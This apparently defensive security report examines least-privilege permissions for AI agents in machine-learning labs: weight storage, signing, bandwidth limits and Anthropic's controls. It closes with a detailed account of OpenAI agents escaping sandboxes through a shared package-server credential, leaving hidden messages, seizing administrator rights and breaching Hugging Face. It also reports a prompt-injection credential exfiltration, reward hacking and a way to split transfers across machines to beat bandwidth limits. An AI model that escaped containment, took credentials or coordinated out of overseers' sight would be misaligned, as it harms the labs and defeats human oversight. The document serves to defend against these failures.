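# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents working in machine-learning infrastructure

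## What AI agents do inside an AI lab, and what least privilege asks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or submits jobs to a computing cluster, then takes in the results and goes on to the next step. AI labs now let agents work on the same systems that store the labs' models and train new ones. Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that a program or person should have only the permissions needed for the current task. A lab can apply this rule to its agents in four main ways. It can split a sensitive operation so that no party can carry it out alone (separation of duties), let agents read stored models but not change them, issue each agent short-lived credentials that give access only to named resources, and hold training jobs until someone approves them.

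A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model or train it further. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A training job is a program that someone submits to the cluster to produce or change weights. Many training jobs use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the scores guide the training. The tasks and the grader together make up a reinforcement-learning environment. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and gives its holder that identity's permissions.

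### The work and its scale

Building a model involves editing the training code, preparing data, launching runs, watching them for crashes, and testing the resulting checkpoints. Agents now do part of this work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company uses that model across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, in some settings without frequent human involvement.

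Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area it measured. The company compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators would have a chance to check the figures.

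The one substantial outside assessment comes from METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control, and much of the speed-up in AI development comes from their using models as research assistants, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic has not released the models behind the speed-up. Readers cannot retrace much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

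The agents' access has grown along with their numbers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company now routinely grants such access and considers its developers more productive as a result.

### What agents can reach, and what can go wrong

Six kinds of asset matter most.

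- Training code sets how a model learns. A slip in it can spoil an expensive run without any error message, and an agent with hostile aims could leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw for a later model to exploit.
- Training data shape the behaviour of every model that learns from them. A careless filter can throw out the examples that taught caution. Poisoned examples can teach a behaviour that nobody at the laboratory chose.
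- Graders turn a model's answers into scores, and training follows the scores. If an agent loosens a test by mistake, the next model learns to satisfy the loose test. An agent that can edit the grader of its own experiment can also make a failed experiment look like a success.
- Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a checkpoint destroys the computing time that went into it. Once a copy leaves the laboratory, its holder can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards, and nobody can call it back.
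- The job scheduler is the program that shares out the cluster's processors. An agent with broad rights over it can cancel colleagues' jobs in error, or start a training job that nobody asked for.
- Credentials open everything else. An agent that comes across a researcher's key in a configuration file can do whatever the researcher can do, however narrow its own permissions are.

It helps to distinguish four harms. Theft means weights, code or data leave the lab, whether an outside attacker takes them or a model copies itself out. Accidental damage means an agent deletes or corrupts something while trying to do its job. Sabotage is deliberate tampering that nobody asked for. Unapproved training of a successor means an agent uses the lab's machines to train a model that nobody authorised, which may involve no theft or damage.

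Anthropic's documents differ on whether accidents count as sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, counts inadvertent tampering as sabotage and lists innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the causes. The April update on Mythos Preview covers much the same threat but excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse by people. The narrower definition seems better for thinking about permissions, because an agent that deletes the wrong directory has no reason to hide it, whereas a saboteur would try to leave no trace in the logs.

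The April update lists six routes by which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do serious harm. It could deliberately underperform across safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of its successors. It could copy its own weights out and run elsewhere, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. Permissions block some of these routes much better than others. A model cannot copy out weights it cannot read, but an agent working on a safety experiment needs write access to that experiment, and no permission system can detect whether it failed on purpose. Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to perform most of these actions, and Anthropic says it cannot rely solely on limited access to rule out any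 of the six routes.

### Where the rules come from

Least privilege dates from the years when many people first shared one computer. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles in 1974 from his experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded them into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they ask that every program and user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation clerk and a boarding agent may both make and cancel bookings, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list for the flights in his charge. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. A second is that when something does go wrong, investigators have few programs to examine if few hold the relevant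 permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that a system should by default refuse any request that nobody has expressly permitted. A user will soon complain if the designer forgets to grant a permission, but if the designer instead keeps a list of forbidden actions and forgets one, the gap may go unnoticed for years.

The same tutorial recommends "separation of privilege", which means requiring two keys to open a lock where feasible. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box.

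David Clark and David Wilson brought a related idea, separation of duties, from accounting into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Separation of duties divides a whole procedure among several people, whereas separation of privilege requires two keys to open one lock. In their example of a company purchase, a different employee handles each step: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. An employee who invents a purchase gets no money from it, because no colleague will have recorded a delivery. The protection fails if the employees conspire. The equivalent in an AI lab would be to prevent whoever writes a training job from also approving its launch.

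Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure that can happen even when every permission check works as designed. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler is the deputy in Hardy's title. It had authority from one party and took instructions from another, with no way to keep the two separate.

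Agents are often in this position. In February 2026, during an internal security test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into launching the coding agent Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24. Because the instructions came from the agent's legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits in the environment reliably stop such an attack, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing message whatever its purpose.

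### Why agents fit neither of the usual accounts

Organisations have long granted permissions in two ways. Employees typically get standing access, meaning permission that is always in force, to most of what their job might require. Employers accept that this is more access than an employee may need because they can rely on the employee's judgement, and because a person who does harm can be fired or prosecuted. Programs get service accounts. For example, a nightly backup program reads certain disks and writes to another, and an administrator can work out the permissions it needs by reading its code.

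An agent is software, like the backup program, but nobody can list its actions in advance. It receives its task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. A task may take many steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate that Mythos Preview can complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled humans at least 16 hours. Greater skill does not clearly make the steps easier to foresee. Anthropic's engineers have found that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also more inventive, and often reach a goal in a way that no written rule forbids because nobody foresaw it. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach) to finish a task.

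Treating agents as employees is difficult because they make decisions faster than any staff of human reviewers could check them. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or over 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. A laboratory that wants to check every action therefore needs an approval classifier, a model that allows each proposed action, blocks it or passes it to a person. These classifiers make errors, and OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor". Perhaps the best argument for permissions is that an agent cannot alter a file it has no permission to write to, even when the monitor misses something.

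The employee model also assumes that employees differ. Many of a laboratory's agents are copies of one model with the same weights, so if a misleading file or badly worded instruction causes one copy to make a mistake, it may well do the same to thousands. This weakens separation of duties in particular. Clark and Wilson's scheme relies on several people being unlikely to conspire, but two copies of a model can make the same mistake without conspiring. A second copy with different instructions and a fresh view of the work will still catch some errors, but its approval is not an independent check.

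### A small task and its permissions

Suppose that a researcher asks an agent to test three learning rates, starting from an existing checkpoint, and to report the results. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest method,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient measures how the model's error changes as that weight changes. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes computing time. The agent reads the training script, makes three versions that differ only in the learning rate, and submits them as three jobs. It watches the error in each, runs the grader on the three resulting models, and writes its report. Say that each job uses eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the training) for six hours, which makes 144 GPU-hours in all.

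| Resource | What the task needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Read this one checkpoint | Overwrite or delete it; read other checkpoints |
| Storage for results | Write to one new directory | Write anywhere else |
| Job scheduler | Submit three jobs, up to 144 GPU-hours | Exceed the budget; cancel other people's jobs |
| Training code | Read it; change the learning rate in a private copy | Change the shared version |
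| Training data | Read the set that the script uses | Add, remove or alter examples |
| Grader | Run it and see the scores | Edit it |
| Credentials | One that covers the permissions in this column and expires with the task | The researcher's own credentials; the power to issue new ones |
| Network | Reach the cluster's storage and scheduler | Reach the internet |
| Finished models | Save them in the results directory | Release them or put them into service |

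The credentials entry describes a scoped credential, which covers only named resources and actions and usually lasts a short time. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork uses a similar approach. The user's own credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine receives a token with reduced permissions for that session only.

The table lists permission to read the checkpoint, but a program can copy anything it can read, so read-only storage protects the original from damage but not, by itself, from theft. A laboratory could restrict access further by letting the agent name a checkpoint that only the training job can open. But the agent wrote the code that the job runs. If the job had wider permissions than the agent, it would be another confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, and the agent could use it to fetch data that the agent cannot reach itself.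 The job therefore needs limits as narrow as the agent's, along with egress control, which restricts where a system may send data or how fast.

The scheduler poses a harder problem. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the denial of its use to others. An agent that reads one checkpoint, writes to one directory and stays within its GPU budget commits none of these in any obvious way. Yet those three permissions are enough to train a modified successor to the model on a small scale. The budget limits how much training the agent can do, but not what the model learns. To control that, the laboratory needs an approval gate, which stops the job until a person or a separate system approves it. The approver has to check the code and data as well as the number of GPUs.

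## Protecting model weights: Anthropic's storage and access controls

A job that trains a modified successor has to start from existing weights, so a laboratory can also step in earlier, when an agent or its job opens a checkpoint. Access to a model covers three separate permissions: using the model through an inference service (a program that keeps the weights in memory and answers requests), reading the weight files, and writing weight files, either by saving new ones or by replacing existing ones.

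### Using, reading and writing

An incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and reading its files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used it for work outside their assignments and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken any weights, and a company can end this kind of access by cancelling the key.

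Permission to read a model's weight files gives more access than permission to use the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's summary of the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations and offers Claude Fable 5 generally, although the two have identical weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anyone who could read Fable 5's weight files would therefore also have Mythos 5.

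Someone who can only use a model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The same summary reports that Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the second model gets measurably better at high-risk tasks such as offensive hacking. An agent that generates training data could collect that many in an ordinary day's work, so it makes sense to limit requests even for agents that cannot access weight files.

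| Research task | Use through a service | Read weight files | Write weight files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a benchmark, grade answers, generate training examples | Yes | No | No |
| Study the values inside a model as it works | Sometimes enough | Usually | No |
| Fine-tune a checkpoint, or resume a crashed run | No | Yes, by the job | New files only |
| Convert weights to a smaller number format | No | Yes | New files only |
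| Put a new model into service | No | Yes, by the service | No, only change which checkpoint the service loads |
| Clear out old checkpoints | No | No | Delete only |

Much of what agents do falls in the first row. The second row is harder to classify, because a laboratory could build a service that runs the model and returns only the internal values a researcher requests, but few experiments justify that engineering work on their own. None of these tasks requires overwriting an existing checkpoint, so a laboratory can remove that permission from agents with little effect on research.

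### Storage that agents can read but not change

On an ordinary shared disk, anyone with write access to a directory can usually overwrite the files in it. Read-only storage removes write access from agents and the jobs they launch, and gives it to one small program, the checkpoint writer.

1. The training job saves its new weights in a temporary area and asks the writer to store them. The job itself cannot write to the permanent store.
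2. The writer checks which job sent the request and whether that job had permission to produce a checkpoint.
3. It computes a content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of the file, and stores the file under a new version number. The storage system rejects any attempt to overwrite or delete that version before a set date.
4. The writer signs a record that contains the hash, the job's identity and the hash of the checkpoint from which the job started. Signing requires a secret key that only the writer holds.
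5. Any program that later loads the checkpoint recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and stops if either check fails.

With the common hash function SHA-256, a loader accepts a file *f* only if

SHA-256(*f*) = *h*,

where *h* is the hash in the signed record. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated fingerprint, and someone who wanted a different file with the same fingerprint would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files. The signature is necessary because a hash alone proves little. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash will pass the check.

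File names offer no comparable protection. In July 2026 an agent at OpenAI stored its own content in a software cache under the name of a trusted program image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute, but a program that requested the image by name would have received it, whereas one that requested it by hash would have rejected it. Agents there also recovered a signing key for the same system and issued themselves administrator credentials, so a laboratory that relies on signatures has to keep its signing key on a machine where no agent's code runs.

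Under this design, deploying a model is a separate step. The inference service loads the version named in a short record, such as "production = version 412", which only a few people or programs can change. An agent with read-only access cannot alter version 412 or point the service at another model.

Old versions of the weights also let a laboratory undo mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The post does not describe how the checkpoint was stored. In the same month Anthropic published a list of ten controls to protect its weights from theft, none of which concerns overwriting or deletion.

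Keeping every version of a 2-terabyte checkpoint saved hourly for 30 days takes 1,440 terabytes, so a laboratory eventually has to delete most versions. Deletion needs its own narrow permission and a waiting period, because an agent that clears disk space can do as much damage as one that overwrites files.

As in the learning-rate task, an agent that may read a checkpoint can still train a changed copy of it, and the copy need not even be large. In low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning, training leaves each weight matrix *W* as it was and learns a small correction, so that the model runs with

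*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the correction holds about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, the correction for a 2-terabyte model takes up about 8 gigabytes, which would fit in an ordinary results directory. The original keeps its hash and its signature throughout.

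A valid signature also proves nothing about how a model will behave. If someone poisoned the training data, the writer will sign the resulting checkpoint like any other. An approval gate before training is the place to decide whether a job should create new weights at all.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 covers its more capable models, and the ASL-3 security measures are meant to protect those models' weights from most attackers. The August summary has the same ten controls as the February list. According to the summary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which.

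Two-party approval is the control closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys. When an employee asks for access to weights, a second employee has to approve the request. Anthropic said in 2025 that this makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights, and that high-privilege access also times out automatically.

Requiring two employees to approve access works better for people than for training jobs. A training job has to load a checkpoint whenever it starts or recovers from a crash, often at night, so it is impractical for two employees to approve each load. If they instead approve lasting access for the job's account, the job becomes a confused deputy, because any agent-written code it runs can use that access even if neither employee has seen the code.

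Most of the ten controls seem designed to stop an outside thief. The last column below describes how each would apply to an agent already running inside the cluster, as inferred from Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Control | What it does | Effect on an agent inside the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow the transfer of data out of sensitive environments | Slow copying out; do not affect copying within the cluster |
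| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Works if the agent needs new access; does nothing if its job already has it |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets employee devices run only approved software | Little, since the agent's code runs elsewhere |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent theft of logins through fake pages | Little, once someone has logged in |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices to systems with weights | Little, since the agent is already past this check |
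| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights outside the security perimeter | Apply in full; copies inside the perimeter remain possible |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes privileged cloud identities prove themselves again each hour | Limits how long the agent can use a borrowed session |
| Network segmentation | Separates environments of different sensitivity | Works if the agent's own segment holds no weights |
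| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Applies, but may raise the alarm after the fact |
| Network source policies | Reject privileged operations from unapproved locations | Little, since the agent's requests come from an approved one |

The effectiveness of hourly re-authentication depends on how the identity is renewed. An agent cannot extend its session alone if a person has to touch a hardware key, but the hourly limit does very little if a script can renew the identity.

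The changes described in Anthropic's August post are more directly relevant to agents. In early April the company began strengthening its defences, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older methods of access control and monitoring. It has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

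Blocking network traffic by default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted, but a configuration change could remove the block. Anthropic guards against this with automatic tests of new infrastructure code proposed by engineers or agents. The tests can check, for example, that two machines that should not exchange traffic still cannot, as Anthropic described in its April update on Mythos Preview.

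Of these changes, the cut in standing access probably matters most for agents, because it removes the permission itself, while the other measures restrict what someone can do with it. It is also the hardest to assess from outside, because the post gives no figure for the accounts that lost standing access or for those that still have it. The same description would fit a cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 or to ten.

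### What a bandwidth limit buys

Blocking outbound traffic cannot be absolute, since clusters have to exchange some data with the outside. A bandwidth limit covers the routes that remain open. It relies on the size of the weights, which Anthropic describes as "multi-terabyte". The time needed to copy them out is

*t* = *S* / *r*,

where *S* is the size of the files and *r* the permitted rate. Take a model of 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, as an illustration. At 10 megabytes a second, copying it takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. At 1 megabyte a second it takes about 23 days.

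The limit slows a theft rather than preventing it, which gives the people watching the network time to notice and cut the connection. If they need six hours, a thief at the higher rate leaves with 216 gigabytes, about 11% of the files, which is not enough for a working model. Hourly re-authentication adds protection because a one-hour session at 10 megabytes a second yields 36 gigabytes, so a thief who relied on stolen sessions would need 56 of them to copy all the files.

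These estimates are fragile. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, at some loss of quality, and the transfer time from 2.3 days to about 14 hours. The limit also has to apply to all traffic together. If each machine may send 10 megabytes a second, an agent that can use 100 machines can send the full 2 terabytes in 33 minutes. A laboratory that runs many agents at once should take this case seriously, because agents that share a task can split a file between them as easily as they split any other job.

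Laboratories need to move checkpoints between data centres for research, which would be impractical at 10 megabytes a second, so these transfers need exceptions to the limit. Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in 2025, when it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An agent with permission to start approved transfers could give an attacker a better way to remove the weights than any hole in the firewall.

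A bandwidth limit also doesn't protect small files. The code that trains a model, the settings of a successful run and the notes on what failed may together take up a few megabytes, which can be sent out in under a second. A competitor might value them as highly as the weights. A laboratory has to protect them by restricting who can read them and where traffic may go.

### Whether an agent counts as an insider

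According to the February Risk Report, all these controls are meant to protect ASL-3 weights from criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not from "sophisticated insiders" or nation-states with new methods of attack. The August edition reportedly keeps both exclusions and adds that no frontier AI developer can yet defend against such attackers.

Anthropic classifies insiders as sophisticated or basic by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. The company's 2025 report defines a basic insider as someone with neither kind of access.

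Anthropic appears to have written the definition for people, since its 2025 standard lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers. But an agent that runs training jobs on a cluster where those jobs load checkpoints can also meet it, because the agent has access to systems that process weights. If "insider" can include software, that agent is in the group the controls are not meant to stop. An agent that only edits documentation, or queries an inference service through a narrow interface, is closer to a basic insider.

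On this reading, a lab can move an agent from one group to the other by changing its permissions, as the August cut in automated accounts with standing access did. Replacing standing access with temporary access on request shortens the time in which something can go wrong, but it would not bring the agent within the scope of what Anthropic claims to defend against, because the definition also covers anyone who can request access.

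The exclusion need not mean that Anthropic has overlooked the danger. The appendix on weight security deals with theft by people, and Anthropic assesses misbehaviour by its own models elsewhere in the same reports, under headings such as a model copying itself out. But Anthropic gives weight security little credit in that separate assessment. It rated the factors that make it unlikely that Mythos Preview would copy itself out and cause serious harm in the April update. It grouped weight security with other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring, and rated the combination a "weak" mitigation. It gave a "moderate" rating to two other factors, that the model probably has no inclination to escape and that the consequences would be limited if it did.

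The first is a judgement about the model's character, and permissions are supposed to make that character matter less. The blogger thezvi (2026) criticises the second in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report's August edition. He sees no reason to presume that an escape by Anthropic's newest internal model, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, would be anything but "quite bad". He also remains unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems. He wrote from the redacted public version of the report, so his doubt is better evidence that the published case is incomplete than that the defences are poor.

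The April update also acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions. Copying weights out is irreversible, so controls against it have to work before or during the act. This favours removing read access and blocking outbound traffic over better logs.

### RAND's security levels and other developers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the research institute RAND, sets out a more general scale. Each of its five security levels corresponds to the kind of attacker that a laboratory could probably withstand.

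| RAND level | Attacker the laboratory could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Anthropic's 2025 security standard, ASL-3, lists the RAND report among the guidance Anthropic would follow "where appropriate". Despite the similar numbering, ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's third level, which includes insiders. ASL-3 covers only insiders who have no access to the systems that process weights. Judged by its stated scope, it meets RAND's third level for criminal groups but not for insiders. For agents, that gap matters more than the distance to RAND's top two levels.

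RAND's first recommendations were to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can reach them. RAND had human thieves in mind, but both steps limit agents equally well if a laboratory counts service accounts as well as people among those with access.

OpenAI's account of its July incident describes some of its own defences, mostly for the network around its research clusters. The company is using separate firewalls to restrict outbound connections to approved destinations, along with technical controls meant to keep a workload from changing its own network boundary. It also lists "volumetric detection" on approved connections, which presumably means an alarm for unusually large transfers. Such an alarm would complement a bandwidth limit by alerting someone who can stop a copy while the limit slows it.

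### How OpenAI locked down a family of checkpoints

The same account describes how OpenAI had to withdraw access to model weights quickly after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI set out to shut down the family of internal research models chiefly responsible. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads involving the family were shut down and the weights were locked. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it described as "low-traffic".

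OpenAI does not explain why the first search missed this checkpoint. The description suggests that it was still answering occasional requests six days after the reported lockdown. It may have been a separate checkpoint rather than a duplicate of a file OpenAI had already locked, since a model family contains many checkpoints from different points in training. Either way, locking one set of files does not restrict access to any others.

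OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began "rekeying" them, which normally means encrypting files under new keys so that the old keys no longer work. Each of these steps requires a list of where the files are, because a laboratory without one may leave some copies unprotected.

Ordinary research makes such a list hard to keep. Researchers copy a checkpoint to a faster disk, convert it to a smaller format, fine-tune it for a test or send it to another data centre. Agents with permission to read weights can do all this faster and more often. Anthropic's older and less demanding ASL-2 standard already called for strict rules on copies of weights and for storage only on approved systems. The company's cloud storage restrictions also keep copies from spreading beyond places it can search.

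A checkpoint writer's signed records would help with part of the search. A scan for a known hash finds every exact copy, whatever its name, but misses a copy that someone has converted or trained for even one more step, because that file has a different hash. To find those altered copies, the laboratory needs the parent checkpoint named in each record, so that it can trace everything made from a withdrawn model. This tracing fails if a job reads a checkpoint and saves the result somewhere the checkpoint writer doesn't record.

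## One credential shared by many agents: OpenAI's research sandboxes in 2026

OpenAI locked down those checkpoints because agents built on them had escaped their sandboxes and broken into another company's systems. The agents had started with an ordinary permission to install software from an internal server, and many of them logged in to that server with the same credential.

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, published about six weeks after the intrusion. Outsiders have checked only part of it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The researchers did not check what OpenAI says about the damage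 to its own infrastructure, or its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore almost the only source for the events of May and June, although JFrog, which makes the server software, confirms that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in it.

### The intended design

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, a software environment isolated from others on the same machine. An agent inside could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI set network limits separately from the container, and they varied by task. Some runs were to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that enforced central rules.

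Agents that write code often need packages, which are software published for reuse. If every container downloaded them directly from the public registries, each would need a route to the internet. OpenAI instead ran its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a server that fetches packages from the registries, stores copies and supplies them on request. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install packages through this server.

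Some workloads needed access to packages or web pages, and OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

### What the agents could do beyond installing packages

An agent that installs a package needs to read it and nothing more. OpenAI's setup allowed a good deal more.

| Permission | What installing a package requires | What the setup allowed |
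|---|---|---|
| Login | A credential for this run, which expires with it | One credential for many runs |
| Reading | Approved packages | Also files left by other agents; parts of the store without any login |
| Writing | None | Storing files and creating directories |
| The server's own connections | Public package registries | Apparently any internet address |

OpenAI's timeline calls the shared logins "reader" credentials, but agents also used them to store files. The agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw to store files or to read those stored by other agents.

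Sharing a credential causes trouble even when nobody abuses it. Every request arrives under the same identity, so staff cannot tell from the login alone which agent sent it. They also have a reason to hesitate before cancelling the credential, because doing so cuts off every run that depends on it, including those that are causing no problems. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of models' network activity among the risks its controls should address, and a shared login made attribution harder.

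The last row of the table matters most for containment. The containers could not reach the internet, but the package server could. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the server had this access only for downloading and installing packages, but agents found a way to make it send other requests for them. This made the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Apparently, no firewall limited which destinations the server could reach.

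OpenAI could also have prevented reading without a login. In release notes relayed by ToolsLib (2026), JFrog warns that several of the newly repaired flaws could together allow a critical attack if an administrator has turned on anonymous access. JFrog ships the product with that setting off and advises against turning it on in production. OpenAI's server evidently allowed some anonymous access, and OpenAI does not explain why.

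### From a note to an outage

The earliest file on the server that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access. It tried to fetch them through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database that it did not have. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server to request it. A day later other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

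OpenAI's staff later described the result as a message board. Agents running different models and working on different evaluations could all use it, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). The containers still separated the agents, but any agent that could write to the server could use it to get around the separation.

Both May tasks were impossible by mistake. One needed internet access that the run didn't have, and the other needed a file that the team had forgotten to upload. Least privilege means giving an agent every permission its task needs and no others, but the agents in these runs lacked something they needed and also had permissions they didn't need. An agent that lacks something it needs has a reason to test every other permission it holds. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym,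 an evaluation of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On 26 May agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time an internal team saw both an agent using the board and forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, which gave them control of the server.

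A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June after agents scanned the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The alert may have looked normal because the run was a hacking test. If so, the monitoring worked, but nobody had defined what the agents were allowed to attack.

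The activity continued for another week. Late on 4 July it overloaded the package server, which stopped working. While restoring the server, responders found unauthorised accounts and scripts, and concluded that agents had held administrator rights.

### Access without the credential

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. It started a rebuilt server early on 6 July and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. It also blocked the vulnerable routes it had found and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. The rebuild erased the message board. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

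Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

This is the closest the case comes to an experiment on the shared credential. The new measures closed the route agents had used to turn an ordinary login into an administrator's. But OpenAI had removed the credential while leaving in place two of the permissions that made it dangerous. The rebuilt server let callers create directories without logging in, and agents wrote their messages in the directory names. The server could also still connect to the internet, so another unknown flaw was enough to restore the agents' access. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would have fared against a server that nobody could write to and that could connect only to package registries.

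The board would have been hard to prevent through the server's own settings. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could create the directories with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, the product isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. If so, agents given the narrowest available role could still have left messages, because administrators can remove only those permissions that the software lets them remove separately.

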